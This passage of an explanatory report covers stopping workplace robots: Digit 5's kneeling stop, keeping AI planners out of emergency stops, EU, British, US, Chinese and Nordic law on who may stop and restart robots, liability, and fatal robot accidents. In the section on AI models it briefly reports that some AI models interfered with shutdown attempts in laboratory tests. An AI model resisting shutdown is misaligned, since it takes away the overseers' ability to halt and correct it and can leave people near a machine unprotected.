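China may go further and make some rules compulsory. The Xinhua journalists 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the industry ministry opened a consultation in December on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one each on mechanical and electrical safety. These are plans to write standards, so a buyer cannot yet check a robot against them.

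Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

### A robot that kneels

Agility has so far kept its working Digit robots behind barriers. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 (presumably feet) plexiglass enclosure. A small firm with one robot might also struggle to find the space.

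In September 2026, the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without a fence. The robot uses cameras and AI to detect people, then moves away, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner. The posture makes good engineering sense because a kneeling robot has less far to fall, and if it is stable without its motors, the power can go off safely.

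A promotional video shows that the robot can kneel, but not how reliably it does so with a full load, about 50 pounds (23 kilograms) for Digit 5. Agility has begun to have the system checked, and according to NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for detecting people, the two companies will assess Digit's safety software and AI components before a third party certifies them. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports performance level d for the safety functions of Digit's onboard controller, but that rating does not establish how reliably the robot keeps its balance during a stop.

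Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that a manager will also be able to stop Digit 5 "in an instant" with a handheld device from FORT Robotics. Walking robots take time to stop, and the smaller G1 needed up to a second. Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027, so a buyer still has time to ask for its measured stopping time, with and without a load.

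### Keeping the AI model out of the stop

Many newer robots use a large AI model to turn instructions and camera images into a plan of action. A walking robot needs its balancing software to stop safely, but it does not need this planner, so the stop signal should bypass the planner. The planner may have caused the emergency, may have frozen, or may be waiting for a reply from a distant server. Nobody can give it a failure rate like that of a contactor. In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

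Digit's onboard safety controller is an example of this separation. Agility Robotics says it can intervene when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The Siemens cell also has a separate safety controller, but the program that receives its commands runs on the same computer as the balancing software. If that computer fails, it could both block the stop command and cause the robot to lose its balance.

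AI can still help to trigger stops, as it does when Digit 5 detects a person. Ding and colleagues similarly added an obstacle sensor that could stop their G1, but they did not rely on it in the safety assessment because they had not established its reliability. A sensible rule would let software of unproven reliability trigger an extra stop but never cancel, delay or reset one.

Under this rule, a spoken "stop" counts as a pause, not an emergency stop, if it goes through the AI model. Staff need to know this because their natural reaction will be to shout. Before buying, the employer can ask the supplier to freeze the planning software while the robot is moving and then press the emergency stop. If the robot keeps moving, the stop depends on the planning software.

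### When stopping at once does harm

Even a robot that stops without falling may stop at a bad moment. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) give the example of a robot that loses its permission to continue while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If it freezes halfway, the patient is left hanging between the two. They argue that withdrawing a robot's permission to work is different from physically stopping it.

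Under one proposal, the robot first slows down and loses most of its autonomy. It then continues its current movement only to a safe intermediate point, such as returning a patient to a supported position or placing a load on the nearest safe surface, and signals for a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so within a set time, it makes a controlled stop. Power can still be cut immediately if there is a collision or excessive force.

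Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested the scheme. Its last step would make a legged robot fall, so legged robots need a different last step. In a small firm the weak point is the handover, because the only qualified person may be out on a delivery. The most important part of the plan is then what the robot does when nobody comes.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that firms define approved exit states, the conditions in which a robot may end an interrupted task. Some machines already have suitable exit states in their control software, but someone has to check that they cover every stage of the job. The firm should also record who approved each exit state and how quickly a withdrawn permission reaches the motors.

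This can fit with the rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing an emergency stop, if the exits are built into the robot beforehand. For a humanoid carrying a crate, the approved exit might be to plant both feet, kneel and keep hold of the crate. If the robot has pinned someone against a shelf, holding still is the wrong exit, and people need a way to free that person without restarting the job.

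Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the plan by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the result with the approved exit. A small firm could do this in an afternoon with the supplier present, the crate empty and everyone outside the robot's reach. The tests should include awkward moments, such as when the robot has one foot in the air or the crate is halfway onto a shelf.

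## Who the law lets stop a robot, and who answers for it

Engineers who build a working stop still cannot settle who may use it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, splits that legal problem into four questions: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, wrote mainly about AI agents, but the questions also fit the wholesaler's aisle well. The worker can stop the truck with its button, but perhaps not the software that sends the next one. The owner is out, so nobody can tell the worker whether she may stop it. A strip of film on the forks may or may not justify a stop. The technician on the phone knows the truck better than she does but cannot see it.

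Perez searched forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, a treaty, technical standards and company policies, for rules on stopping a system. Only seven contain a binding rule: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian act on labelling AI content. Of these, only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The others provide for measures such as suspending a service or ending a licence. None of the forty fully specifies when a stopped system may run again.

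Robot owners are in a better position than this suggests. Perez's count leaves out laws on older activities that have since come to involve AI, such as vehicle codes. It also leaves out machinery law and workplace safety law, which have required stop buttons for decades. An owner will find most of the answers in those two areas of law, although they are clearer about what the machine must have than about who may restart it.

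### What the machine must have

European law has separate rules for making a machine and for using it. The maker's duties come from the Machinery Directive of 2006 until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. A truck that reaches the market before that date stays under the directive, even if the wholesaler leases it years later.

Both laws require an emergency stop on most machines, with exceptions for hand-held machines and cases where a button would not reduce the risk. Their rules on resetting the button and on not using it in place of guards match those of ISO 13850.

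The Machinery Regulation adds rules for mobile machines that operate safely without an operator's constant involvement. If such a machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor's controls must work only while the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

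A manufacturer that sells such a truck from late January will therefore have to design it so that the technician on the phone cannot restart it without seeing it. This design rule does not determine who the supervisor is, how many trucks that person may watch, or whether anyone is available by phone after six.

### When a small firm becomes the maker

A firm with nine staff can become a manufacturer without meaning to. EU law treats anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use as its manufacturer. For example, somebody has to finish MiR's partly completed pallet truck, assess the risks, sign the declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. If the owner does this to save the integrator's fee, the owner becomes the manufacturer and, by signing, takes responsibility for the whole machine.

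The same can happen with a robot that arrives complete. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machinery it affects. The change can be to hardware or software, but it must come after the robot is on the market or in use, and the original maker must not have foreseen or planned it. It must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

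Redrawing a truck's route on its map would not normally meet this test, nor would adding a wall button as the maker's manual describes. A change would probably meet it if the owner paid a programmer to raise the truck's speed above the maker's limit, then connected a new light curtain to the safety controller to make the higher speed acceptable. Fitting a taller load frame that needs a counterweight to stop the truck tipping over would probably meet it too.

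For most robots, the new manufacturer can carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body, but one must take part if machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. The regulation requires these bodies to consider small firms' needs when setting fees, but it does not guarantee a discount.

Perez criticises a similar transfer in the AI Act. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its legal provider, while the company that built it only has to cooperate with the new provider and give it information and reasonable technical access. The duty to act can therefore pass to the company less able to stop the system. A wholesaler that has changed a truck's speed limit is in a similar position, because it has to vouch for brakes it did not design.

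### Whether the AI Act reaches a robot

Two articles of the AI Act matter most for stopping a robot. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that a person can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The firm must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions.

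Until this summer, both articles were due to apply to AI safety components in machinery. Then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Commission has to carry over the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so a requirement for a way to stop the AI should return. It does not have to carry over Article 26. Unless the Commission or the legislature goes further, the maker will have to supply the small firm with a robot that can be stopped, but the AI rules will not require the firm to name a competent overseer or to take a suspect robot out of use. General workplace law has to cover both duties.

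The loss may be smaller than it looks. As Perez points out, Article 26 leaves the user to judge whether there is a risk using the provider's instructions, and gives the user no independent way to find one. A wholesaler with nine staff could hardly test for itself how well a robot detects people.

Trade unions are more worried. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's position. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system. They argue that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as data governance and bias.

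The Machinery Regulation does address AI in part. It requires outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions, and it requires certain autonomous machines to record data on the safety decisions their software makes. The data must be kept for a year. These records are meant to prove compliance to an authority that asks for them, and a forklift driver or safety representative has no right to them under that rule.

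Ståhl and Romani also warn that technical standards cannot replace legal duties in the meantime. Makers may rely on the AI Act's standards until the machinery rules have their own. But by this October, only one of the standards requested for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025).

Whether these future rules cover a particular piece of software depends partly on whether it is a safety component. The European Union now includes in that category AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety. A learned controller that keeps a humanoid robot upright seems to qualify, while software that chooses which order to pick first does not seem to.

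The AI Act can still apply in a warehouse through its list of high-risk uses, which includes software that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behaviour, or monitors and evaluates their performance. If the fleet software also scores the pickers' performance, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to that function from December 2027.

The dates below take account of the July amendment. The last row concerns compensation for injuries from defective products.

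| European law | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | Machines marketed before 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as evaluating workers | From 2 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive of 2024 | Products marketed or first used after 9 December 2026 |

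### What European employers and workers may do

Directive 89/391, Europe's basic law on safety at work, dates from 1989 and takes effect through each country's legislation. It makes the employer responsible for safety in every aspect of the work, even when the employer hires an outside expert and even though workers have safety duties of their own.

Article 7 requires the employer to designate one or more workers to handle safety, give them enough time to do it, and not disadvantage them for it. If nobody in the firm is competent, the employer must bring in somebody from outside. Each country may also let employers in certain kinds and sizes of firm handle safety themselves, provided they are competent. German accident insurers, for example, offer a scheme in which owners of firms with up to 50 staff take training and then decide when to call in a specialist.

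This is practical for a firm of nine, but it means a worker with doubts about the truck must raise them with the person whose order is late.

Under Article 8, workers who leave a dangerous area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger must not suffer for it. The employer must also ensure that workers who cannot reach their immediate superior can act against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or others. They may use their knowledge and any technical means they have, which plainly includes a truck's emergency stop. The employer must not ask anyone to resume work while the danger remains, except in special cases with good reasons.

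The protection covers only imminent danger, and film trailing from the forks of a stationary truck may not qualify if nobody is close to it. A worker also loses the protection if she acts carelessly or negligently. This may lead her to weigh the consequences before pressing the stop, although under ISO 13850 designers should make that unnecessary. The employer can protect workers in these cases by giving everyone stop authority, meaning permission to stop the robot without asking first and without penalty. No European directive expressly requires this for a merely precautionary stop.

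A separate directive on work equipment, 2009/104, makes employers responsible for stop controls. Equipment must have a control that brings it to a complete and safe stop, and an emergency stop where the hazards and the normal stopping time call for one. Restarting must take a deliberate action, except where it is part of an automatic machine's normal cycle. A MiR truck that moves off two seconds after its scanner clears presumably relies on that exception. The exception is reasonable when somebody is walking past the truck, but not when somebody is pulling film from its forks, so the employer has to give that person a stop control that keeps the truck from restarting on its own.

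### Britain, the United States and China

In Great Britain, the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 apply whether a firm owns its equipment or hires it. Regulation 16 requires readily accessible emergency stops where appropriate, unless the nature of the hazards and the time the machine normally takes to stop make them unnecessary. The emergency stop must override the ordinary controls.

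The next regulation requires that, as far as reasonably practicable, whoever operates a control can make sure from that position that nobody is in danger. Failing that, the firm needs a system of work that keeps people clear when the machine is about to start, or at least a warning signal. This rule is hard to meet for a supplier who restarts trucks from an office in another town. A British safety inspector can also stop the robot by issuing a notice that prohibits the activity at once if it risks serious injury.

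US federal law has no standard specifically for robots, so the hazards they create fall under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The clause requires every employer, however small, to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, the government must show that the hazard was recognised and that a feasible remedy existed. An employer with a mobile robot would struggle to deny that the hazard was recognised, because OSHA warns in its published guide for inspectors that such a robot could drive into a worker.

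The American robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts ISO 10218 and adds a part for users, the employers who run the robots. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, but OSHA can use it as evidence of what the industry recognises and considers feasible. An owner who has read only the supplier's manual may therefore have missed duties that an inspector will ask about.

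The most useful US text on restarts is the lockout rule. Before anyone removes a lock, someone must check that tools are out of the machine and people are clear. Normally, only the worker who fitted the lock may remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer may have it removed only under a set procedure, which includes checking that the worker is off site, trying to contact them, and making sure they know the lock is gone before they start their next shift. This gives restart authority, the power to decide that a stopped robot may run again, to the person with the most to lose from a mistake. But the rule applies only when the job requires lockout, not after an ordinary emergency stop.

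The rule also covers the supplier's visiting technician. The technician's employer and the host firm must tell each other about their lockout procedures. Small firms could easily skip this step when the technician is in a hurry.

American workers have a narrower right to refuse dangerous work than European ones. Federal rules protect a worker who refuses a task in good faith when a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to call in an inspector. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to fix the problem. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot shut the robot down on their own authority. If the employer refuses to act, OSHA must ask a federal court for an order.

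China's Work Safety Law lets workers stop work or leave in an emergency that directly threatens their safety, and forbids employers to cut their pay or dismiss them for it. New rules for humanoids may also address responsibility. The industry ministry proposed mandatory standards on 2 December, with comments due by 9 December, and Stan (2026) reports on the ethics standard in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*.

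Under the standard, each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible. The standard would also set duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. It is aimed mainly at care, childcare and public services rather than warehouses, and its one-touch control turns off the robot's emotional mode but not its motors. Investigators would still have to establish who decided to restart a robot, because the identifier shows only which robot was involved.

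### A colleague with the power to halt the work

Sweden and Norway come closest to settling in law who may stop a robot when the owner wants to keep it running. Both give that power to a safety representative, who is normally an employee.

In Sweden, a workplace with at least five regular employees must have a safety representative. If the work involves immediate and serious danger to life or health, and the employer does not correct it when asked, the representative can halt the work until the Work Environment Authority decides. The representative can also stop someone from working alone if safety requires it. In a small warehouse, one person may be alone with the truck on the late shift.

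Workplaces with 50 or more employees must have a safety committee. Where there is no committee, a union may appoint a regional safety representative from outside the firm, as long as it has a member there. This gives workers somebody to call who does not depend on the owner for a job. But a regional representative may look after many workplaces and is unlikely to be on site when something goes wrong with a robot.

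Norwegian firms must also elect a safety representative, though those with fewer than five employees may agree in writing on another arrangement. The limit was ten until the end of 2023, so the nine-person wholesaler can no longer opt out. The representative may halt work that puts life or health in immediate danger if the danger can't be averted any other way, but only as far as necessary. The Labour Inspection Authority then decides whether the work may continue.

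The representative does not have to pay for the lost production in either country. In a dispute, a public authority, not the owner, decides whether work resumes, which separates stopping from restarting much more strongly than two buttons on a control panel do. The procedure is slower than an emergency stop, which anybody can press to save a trapped foot. Its purpose is to let the representative keep the truck out of the aisle until somebody has dealt with the reason the foot was there.

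### Who pays after an injury

An injured worker may have a claim through the employer and another against the companies that supplied the robot. How the two claims interact varies considerably between countries.

In most of the United States, workers' compensation pays regardless of fault, and in return the worker usually cannot sue the employer. Lawyers therefore pursue claims against the maker, the integrator and the rental company. Many states hold businesses that lease out products liable for defects much as they do sellers. German accident insurance also shields the employer from most claims by the worker, but the insurer can recover its costs from an employer who was grossly negligent.

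A British worker can sue their employer for negligence. Under a 1969 act, the employer is also liable for an injury caused by a defect in equipment it provided, even if the maker was at fault. The employer then has to recover the money from the maker. A small firm's compulsory insurance should cover the worker's claim, but the owner may also be prosecuted personally if their neglect led the firm to break safety law.

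The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against suppliers easier for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A truck first marketed in 2025 stays under the old directive of 1985, even if it injures someone in 2028, so two identical trucks in the same aisle may come under different rules. Recording when each truck first reached the market helps a firm tell which rules apply.

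Under both directives, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. It must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a robot's emergency stop does not meet the Machinery Regulation, this presumption could therefore settle much of the case, although the company may try to rebut it.

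The directive provides compensation for people, not firms, and excludes property used only for professional purposes. The worker can claim for a crushed foot, but the wholesaler has to rely on its contracts or insurance to cover damaged racking.

Who is liable depends on what went wrong. If a part inside the truck failed, the claim goes against the truck's maker and perhaps the part's maker. If an integrator completed the machine and connected the wall button to the wrong truck, the integrator may be liable as its manufacturer. A firm that substantially modifies a robot outside the original maker's control and then puts it into use can also count as its manufacturer.

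A rental company that only supplies the robot is less exposed to liability, but it may have to answer for a defect if it cannot name the maker or another responsible company in time. If it imported the robot from outside the EU, it may be liable as the importer. If the robot had no defect but the rental company skipped the brake service it had promised, the claim is for ordinary negligence under national law. The supplier contract may decide which company ultimately bears the cost, but under the directive it cannot take away the injured worker's claim.

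### Blame and the nearest person

The law may spread liability over four companies, but after an accident people often ask first who pressed the button. Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. She argued that the human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

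One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and got much of the blame. Another is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing.

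Elish's argument rests on a close reading of a few famous failures, so it does not establish how often operators are blamed unfairly. Those two crews did make some mistakes. But a worker could also be blamed unfairly for an accident with a pallet truck. If an order is waiting and the supplier's helpline is busy, a worker who cannot tell from MiR's red lights which kind of stop has occurred may restart the truck and injure a colleague. The accident form will probably have a box for operator error, but is less likely to have a place to record that the lights were ambiguous.

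Ståhl and Romani conclude that accountability should rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology, and not with workers. This is a sound rule for liability, but somebody still has to decide whether a stopped truck runs again. Failing to name that person does not protect workers from blame, because the decision then falls to whoever is nearest, who may have no training and may not know that the decision is theirs.

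The laws that assign the role to a specific person show how to make it fair. The worker who fits a lockout device keeps control of the lock. The designated worker under Article 7 gets time for the job and protection from disadvantage. The Swedish and Norwegian representatives can halt work without paying for the delay. All of them have powers that match their tasks, and the operators in Elish's cases largely lacked such powers.

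A small firm can copy this. The person who decides on restarts needs to be able to see the robot, understand why it stopped and refuse a restart without penalty, even when the owner is impatient. The role should cover only that decision. The maker is still responsible for the design, and the employer for training, staffing and work pressure. In a firm of nine, the named person may well be the owner, in which case someone else needs the same training and right to refuse when the owner is out.

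## What accident investigations show about stopping

A right to stop a robot protects people only if somebody uses it in time. In most of the best-documented robot accidents, somebody should have stopped the robot before anyone went near it, and pressing the emergency stop afterwards could do little.

### A forklift that started again by itself

The Washington accident happened on 9 December 2015 at a water bottling plant where driverless forklifts moved pallets. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. If a strip hung in front of a safety sensor, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the strip.

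The victim, a 45-year-old dock coordinator who had worked at the plant for about a year, was in the warehouse when one of these alarms went off. Based on preliminary data, investigators from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries believe he bent or knelt under the raised forks, in a spot the sensor did not cover, to pull out a strip of plastic.

The manual required him to use the emergency stop first, which would have held the forklift still until someone reset it by hand. He apparently skipped this step, and the forklift resumed its task as soon as the plastic was gone. The forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

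Another worker heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw him slumped over the forklift, which then started moving again. The worker hurried over and pressed the emergency stop. Emergency responders arrived within minutes, but the man died.

The forklift seems to have worked as designed. Its sensor detected the plastic and later its removal. Treating an empty sensor field as proof that nobody was at risk was dangerous, because the person who removes an obstruction is usually still beside the machine when the field clears. The two-second delay on MiR's robots would hardly give someone kneeling under the forks time to get out.

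The investigators recommended training on the specific hazards of these vehicles, backed by refresher courses and spot checks. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, add that employers should write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures. State rules already barred employers from letting anyone under raised forks, and the forklift carried signs warning against it.

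According to Claims Journal, the plant then bought long-handled snipping tools for cutting plastic off the forks. This was probably the most useful change, because it protects a worker who forgets to press the button. But neither the tool nor the recommendations remove the automatic restart. A buyer can ask the supplier whether the truck can be set to wait for a person to restart it after any stop with its forks raised.

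A sensor can also start a machine that nobody expects to move. The Nebraska FACE Program, which investigates workplace deaths in that state, reported on a 23-year-old machine operator who died at about 2.30 a.m. in June 1999. His foot tripped a light sensor, and a computer-controlled robotic platform came down on his head.

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by the American company Cruise stopped after a collision on a public road, then moved again and dragged a pedestrian. Perez notes that California suspended the company's permits to run driverless taxis. The case shows the problem of automatic resumption by itself, because nobody had to clear an obstruction and no worker had skipped a procedure. A vehicle that may just have hit someone should stay where it is until a person has checked around and underneath it.

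### Stops that people could not reach or did not know

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) includes a claim from an employee who was working on an automated guided vehicle. He reached underneath it for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand. The vehicle had power, and there was no cage around it.

The claims describe each accident in only one to three sentences and contain no recommendations, so it is unclear whether this man wanted to stop the vehicle or reset it, or what made the wheel turn. Either way, nobody should have to put a hand in a wheel's path to use a safety switch. Before accepting a delivery, an owner can have the supplier switch the vehicle off and then try to reach every switch on it without leaning under or across anything that moves.

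A stop within easy reach can also become useless once the machine has pinned its operator. Schoonover and colleagues describe a worker in Washington State who controlled a demolition robot from a wired unit on his waist. While moving the power cable, he bumped the controls against the robot, which moved and pinned him between a wall and one of its stabilising legs. He had not put it in emergency stop mode. He lost consciousness, according to Claims Journal, and co-workers had to pry him free. He missed several months of work.

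Investigators advised operators of these machines to stay out of the danger zone until the robot is in emergency stop mode or has no power, and to consider using a spotter. Following the first recommendation would have prevented this accident, since a bump against the controls should not move a machine in emergency stop. For longer work within reach of the machine, the operator should use lockout instead. The spotter needs a separate way to stop the robot, because the controls may be trapped along with the operator.

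Workers near a robot may also not know how to stop it. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, in 1981. Urada climbed over the safety fence rather than opening it, accidentally set the robot arm moving while trying to repair it, and was crushed. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues did not know this and could only watch until someone switched the robot off.

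Posch also describes the death of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. The automated inventory system had a fault, so Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a transfer vehicle that was still running struck him from behind. He died instantly, so an emergency stop after the blow could not have saved him, but nobody found him for half an hour. A worker who was pinned but alive might have had to wait just as long, which is a good reason not to let anyone clear a robot's faults alone on a late shift.

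### Going in without cutting the power

Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, had been at the Ajin USA car parts plant in Alabama for about three months when a robot fatally injured her in June 2016. The fullest account of the accident is the judge's decision in *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC*, a case before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. The decision draws on a security camera recording.

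The robots welded dashboards inside fenced cells. Welding dust stuck to the sensors that detect parts, so staff routinely went in to wipe the sensors. The company's written procedure, illustrated with photographs, required staff to put the robots on hold, switch to manual mode and open the gate, which deactivated the robots. Everyone who entered also had to hang a personal lock on the gate so that nobody could close it behind them.

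On the day of the accident, a machine in one cell stopped with a sensor fault. Over about 70 minutes, the camera recorded employees and supervisors going in and out of cells without fitting their locks. In the last 15 minutes, operators did this five times in front of a supervisor who did not intervene. Then several people, including the assembly manager, entered the cell where the machine had stopped. A second supervisor followed, and Elsea went in about half a minute later.

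A worker was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor when a robot started up and its arm pinned her against another machine. Her colleagues eventually freed her, but she died the next morning. Any of the people who went in could have kept the robots off by following the procedure, and the two supervisors could have ordered everyone out, but none of them did.

Managers had known for at least 20 months that staff were bypassing lockout. An email in October 2014 warned about the practice and said that some managers condoned it. The safety manager raised the problem again in November 2015 and, six weeks before the accident, wrote that compliance was "not being strictly enforced". When the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, it admitted that proper lockout would have prevented Elsea's death.

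The company agreed to improve safety and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate, according to OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020). The judge later upheld most of the citations, with penalties of about $1.3 million. The government also cited two staffing agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), so a firm that borrows temporary workers should agree with the agency on who will train them on the robot.

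Ajin had more than 600 employees, but the same failure could easily happen in a firm of nine. Elsea had watched people senior to her walk into the cells without using locks. If an owner reaches into the robot to save a minute, staff will probably do the same, whatever the written procedure requires.

More training might not have prevented the death that led NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, to issue its first alert about robots. The alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), describes a die-casting operator who died that July. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a cooling tank and placed them in a trimming press.

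The operator went into the robot's working area while the robot was running, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor. A safety rail enclosed two sides of the area, and its entrance had an interlock, but he apparently climbed over the rail or went round it. No other sensor was operating to detect him. He may have thought he was safe because he was away from the arm, but the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole.

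*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the death of an operator who had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. Many of his colleagues considered him one of the most skilled operators of the plant's two robots, but colleagues had also warned him not to enter the robot's area the way he did. The plant had about 280 employees and ran around the clock, and staff had recently been working six days a week and sometimes seven.

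NIOSH recommended gates that stop the robot when they open, and backup sensors that stop it if somebody crosses the barrier anywhere else. It also recommended enough space around the robot that no post or pole could trap a person. It advised supervisors to keep people out unless the robot was on "hold", powered down or running slowly. The "hold" option now looks too weak, since a pause can end while someone is still inside.

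When a worker had to be within the robot's reach, NIOSH wanted a second person present who could turn it off. Elsea had several people around her, but the supervisor closest to her was also inside the cell. The second person should stand outside the cell with a stop in reach, know how to use it, and have no other job until the colleague comes out. This is hard for a firm with three people on shift, but easier if it saves the difficult jobs until two people are free.

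Some repairs are hard to do with the power off. In May 2008, Michael Brewer needed to see a robot run through its cycle to repair it at Dura Automotive in Birmingham, England. A solid guard blocked his view, so he watched from inside the guard. The robot struck him, damaging his voice box and almost paralysing one side of his body. According to HRreview, a court fined the company £30,000 plus £20,000 in costs. A window or a camera would have let him watch from outside. In 1984, NIOSH had recommended instruments for diagnosing faults from outside a robot's reach.

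EHS Daily Advisor's *Danger, Will Robinson! The Hazards of the Robotic Workplace* compares Elsea's death with two others from July 2015. A technician died while installing a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, and Wanda Holbrook died during periodic maintenance at a car parts plant in Michigan. None of the three was doing ordinary production work. A firm that trains staff only on the robot's normal job therefore leaves out situations in which robots have killed people.

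### When a late stop still helps

In 2021 an engineer and his team were updating the software of three robots that handled newly made aluminium car parts at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. All three should have been off, but one was still on, and it pinned the engineer and scratched his back and arm. His colleagues ran over and pressed the emergency stop, according to The Washington Times (2023), citing an injury report. He got free but lost his balance and fell backwards down a metal chute for collecting aluminium. He had an open wound on his hand, and Tesla said he needed no time off.

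Two precautions seem obvious, although the injury report is not an investigation with recommendations. Before anyone approaches a group of robots, someone should check that each one is off. Once the robot has stopped, someone should support the trapped person before that person moves, because a hurt, frightened person may fall. This support is especially important beside a loading dock, a pit or a running conveyor.

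The stop was still worth pressing, because the engineer was alive and pinned. A late stop is most useful when harm builds up gradually, and an escalator accident in the Boston area shows how much time people can waste.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders went past for over twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit worker shut the escalator off at 5.21, and McCluskey died of his injuries ten days later.

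About 12 people walked past a man caught in an escalator before somebody called the emergency number after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez notes that two people pulled at him briefly and then moved on. They seem to have thought of pulling him free rather than stopping the escalator. A warehouse worker might react the same way to a colleague whose sleeve is caught in a robot, so a stop drill should teach people to press the button before they pull.

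The riders were allowed to stop the escalator. The transit authority said in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident* that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the red button, and it ran a campaign to remind riders of this. When the same escalator caught a second rider's clothing at the end of July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead pressed it and that the rider who was caught hurt a hand.

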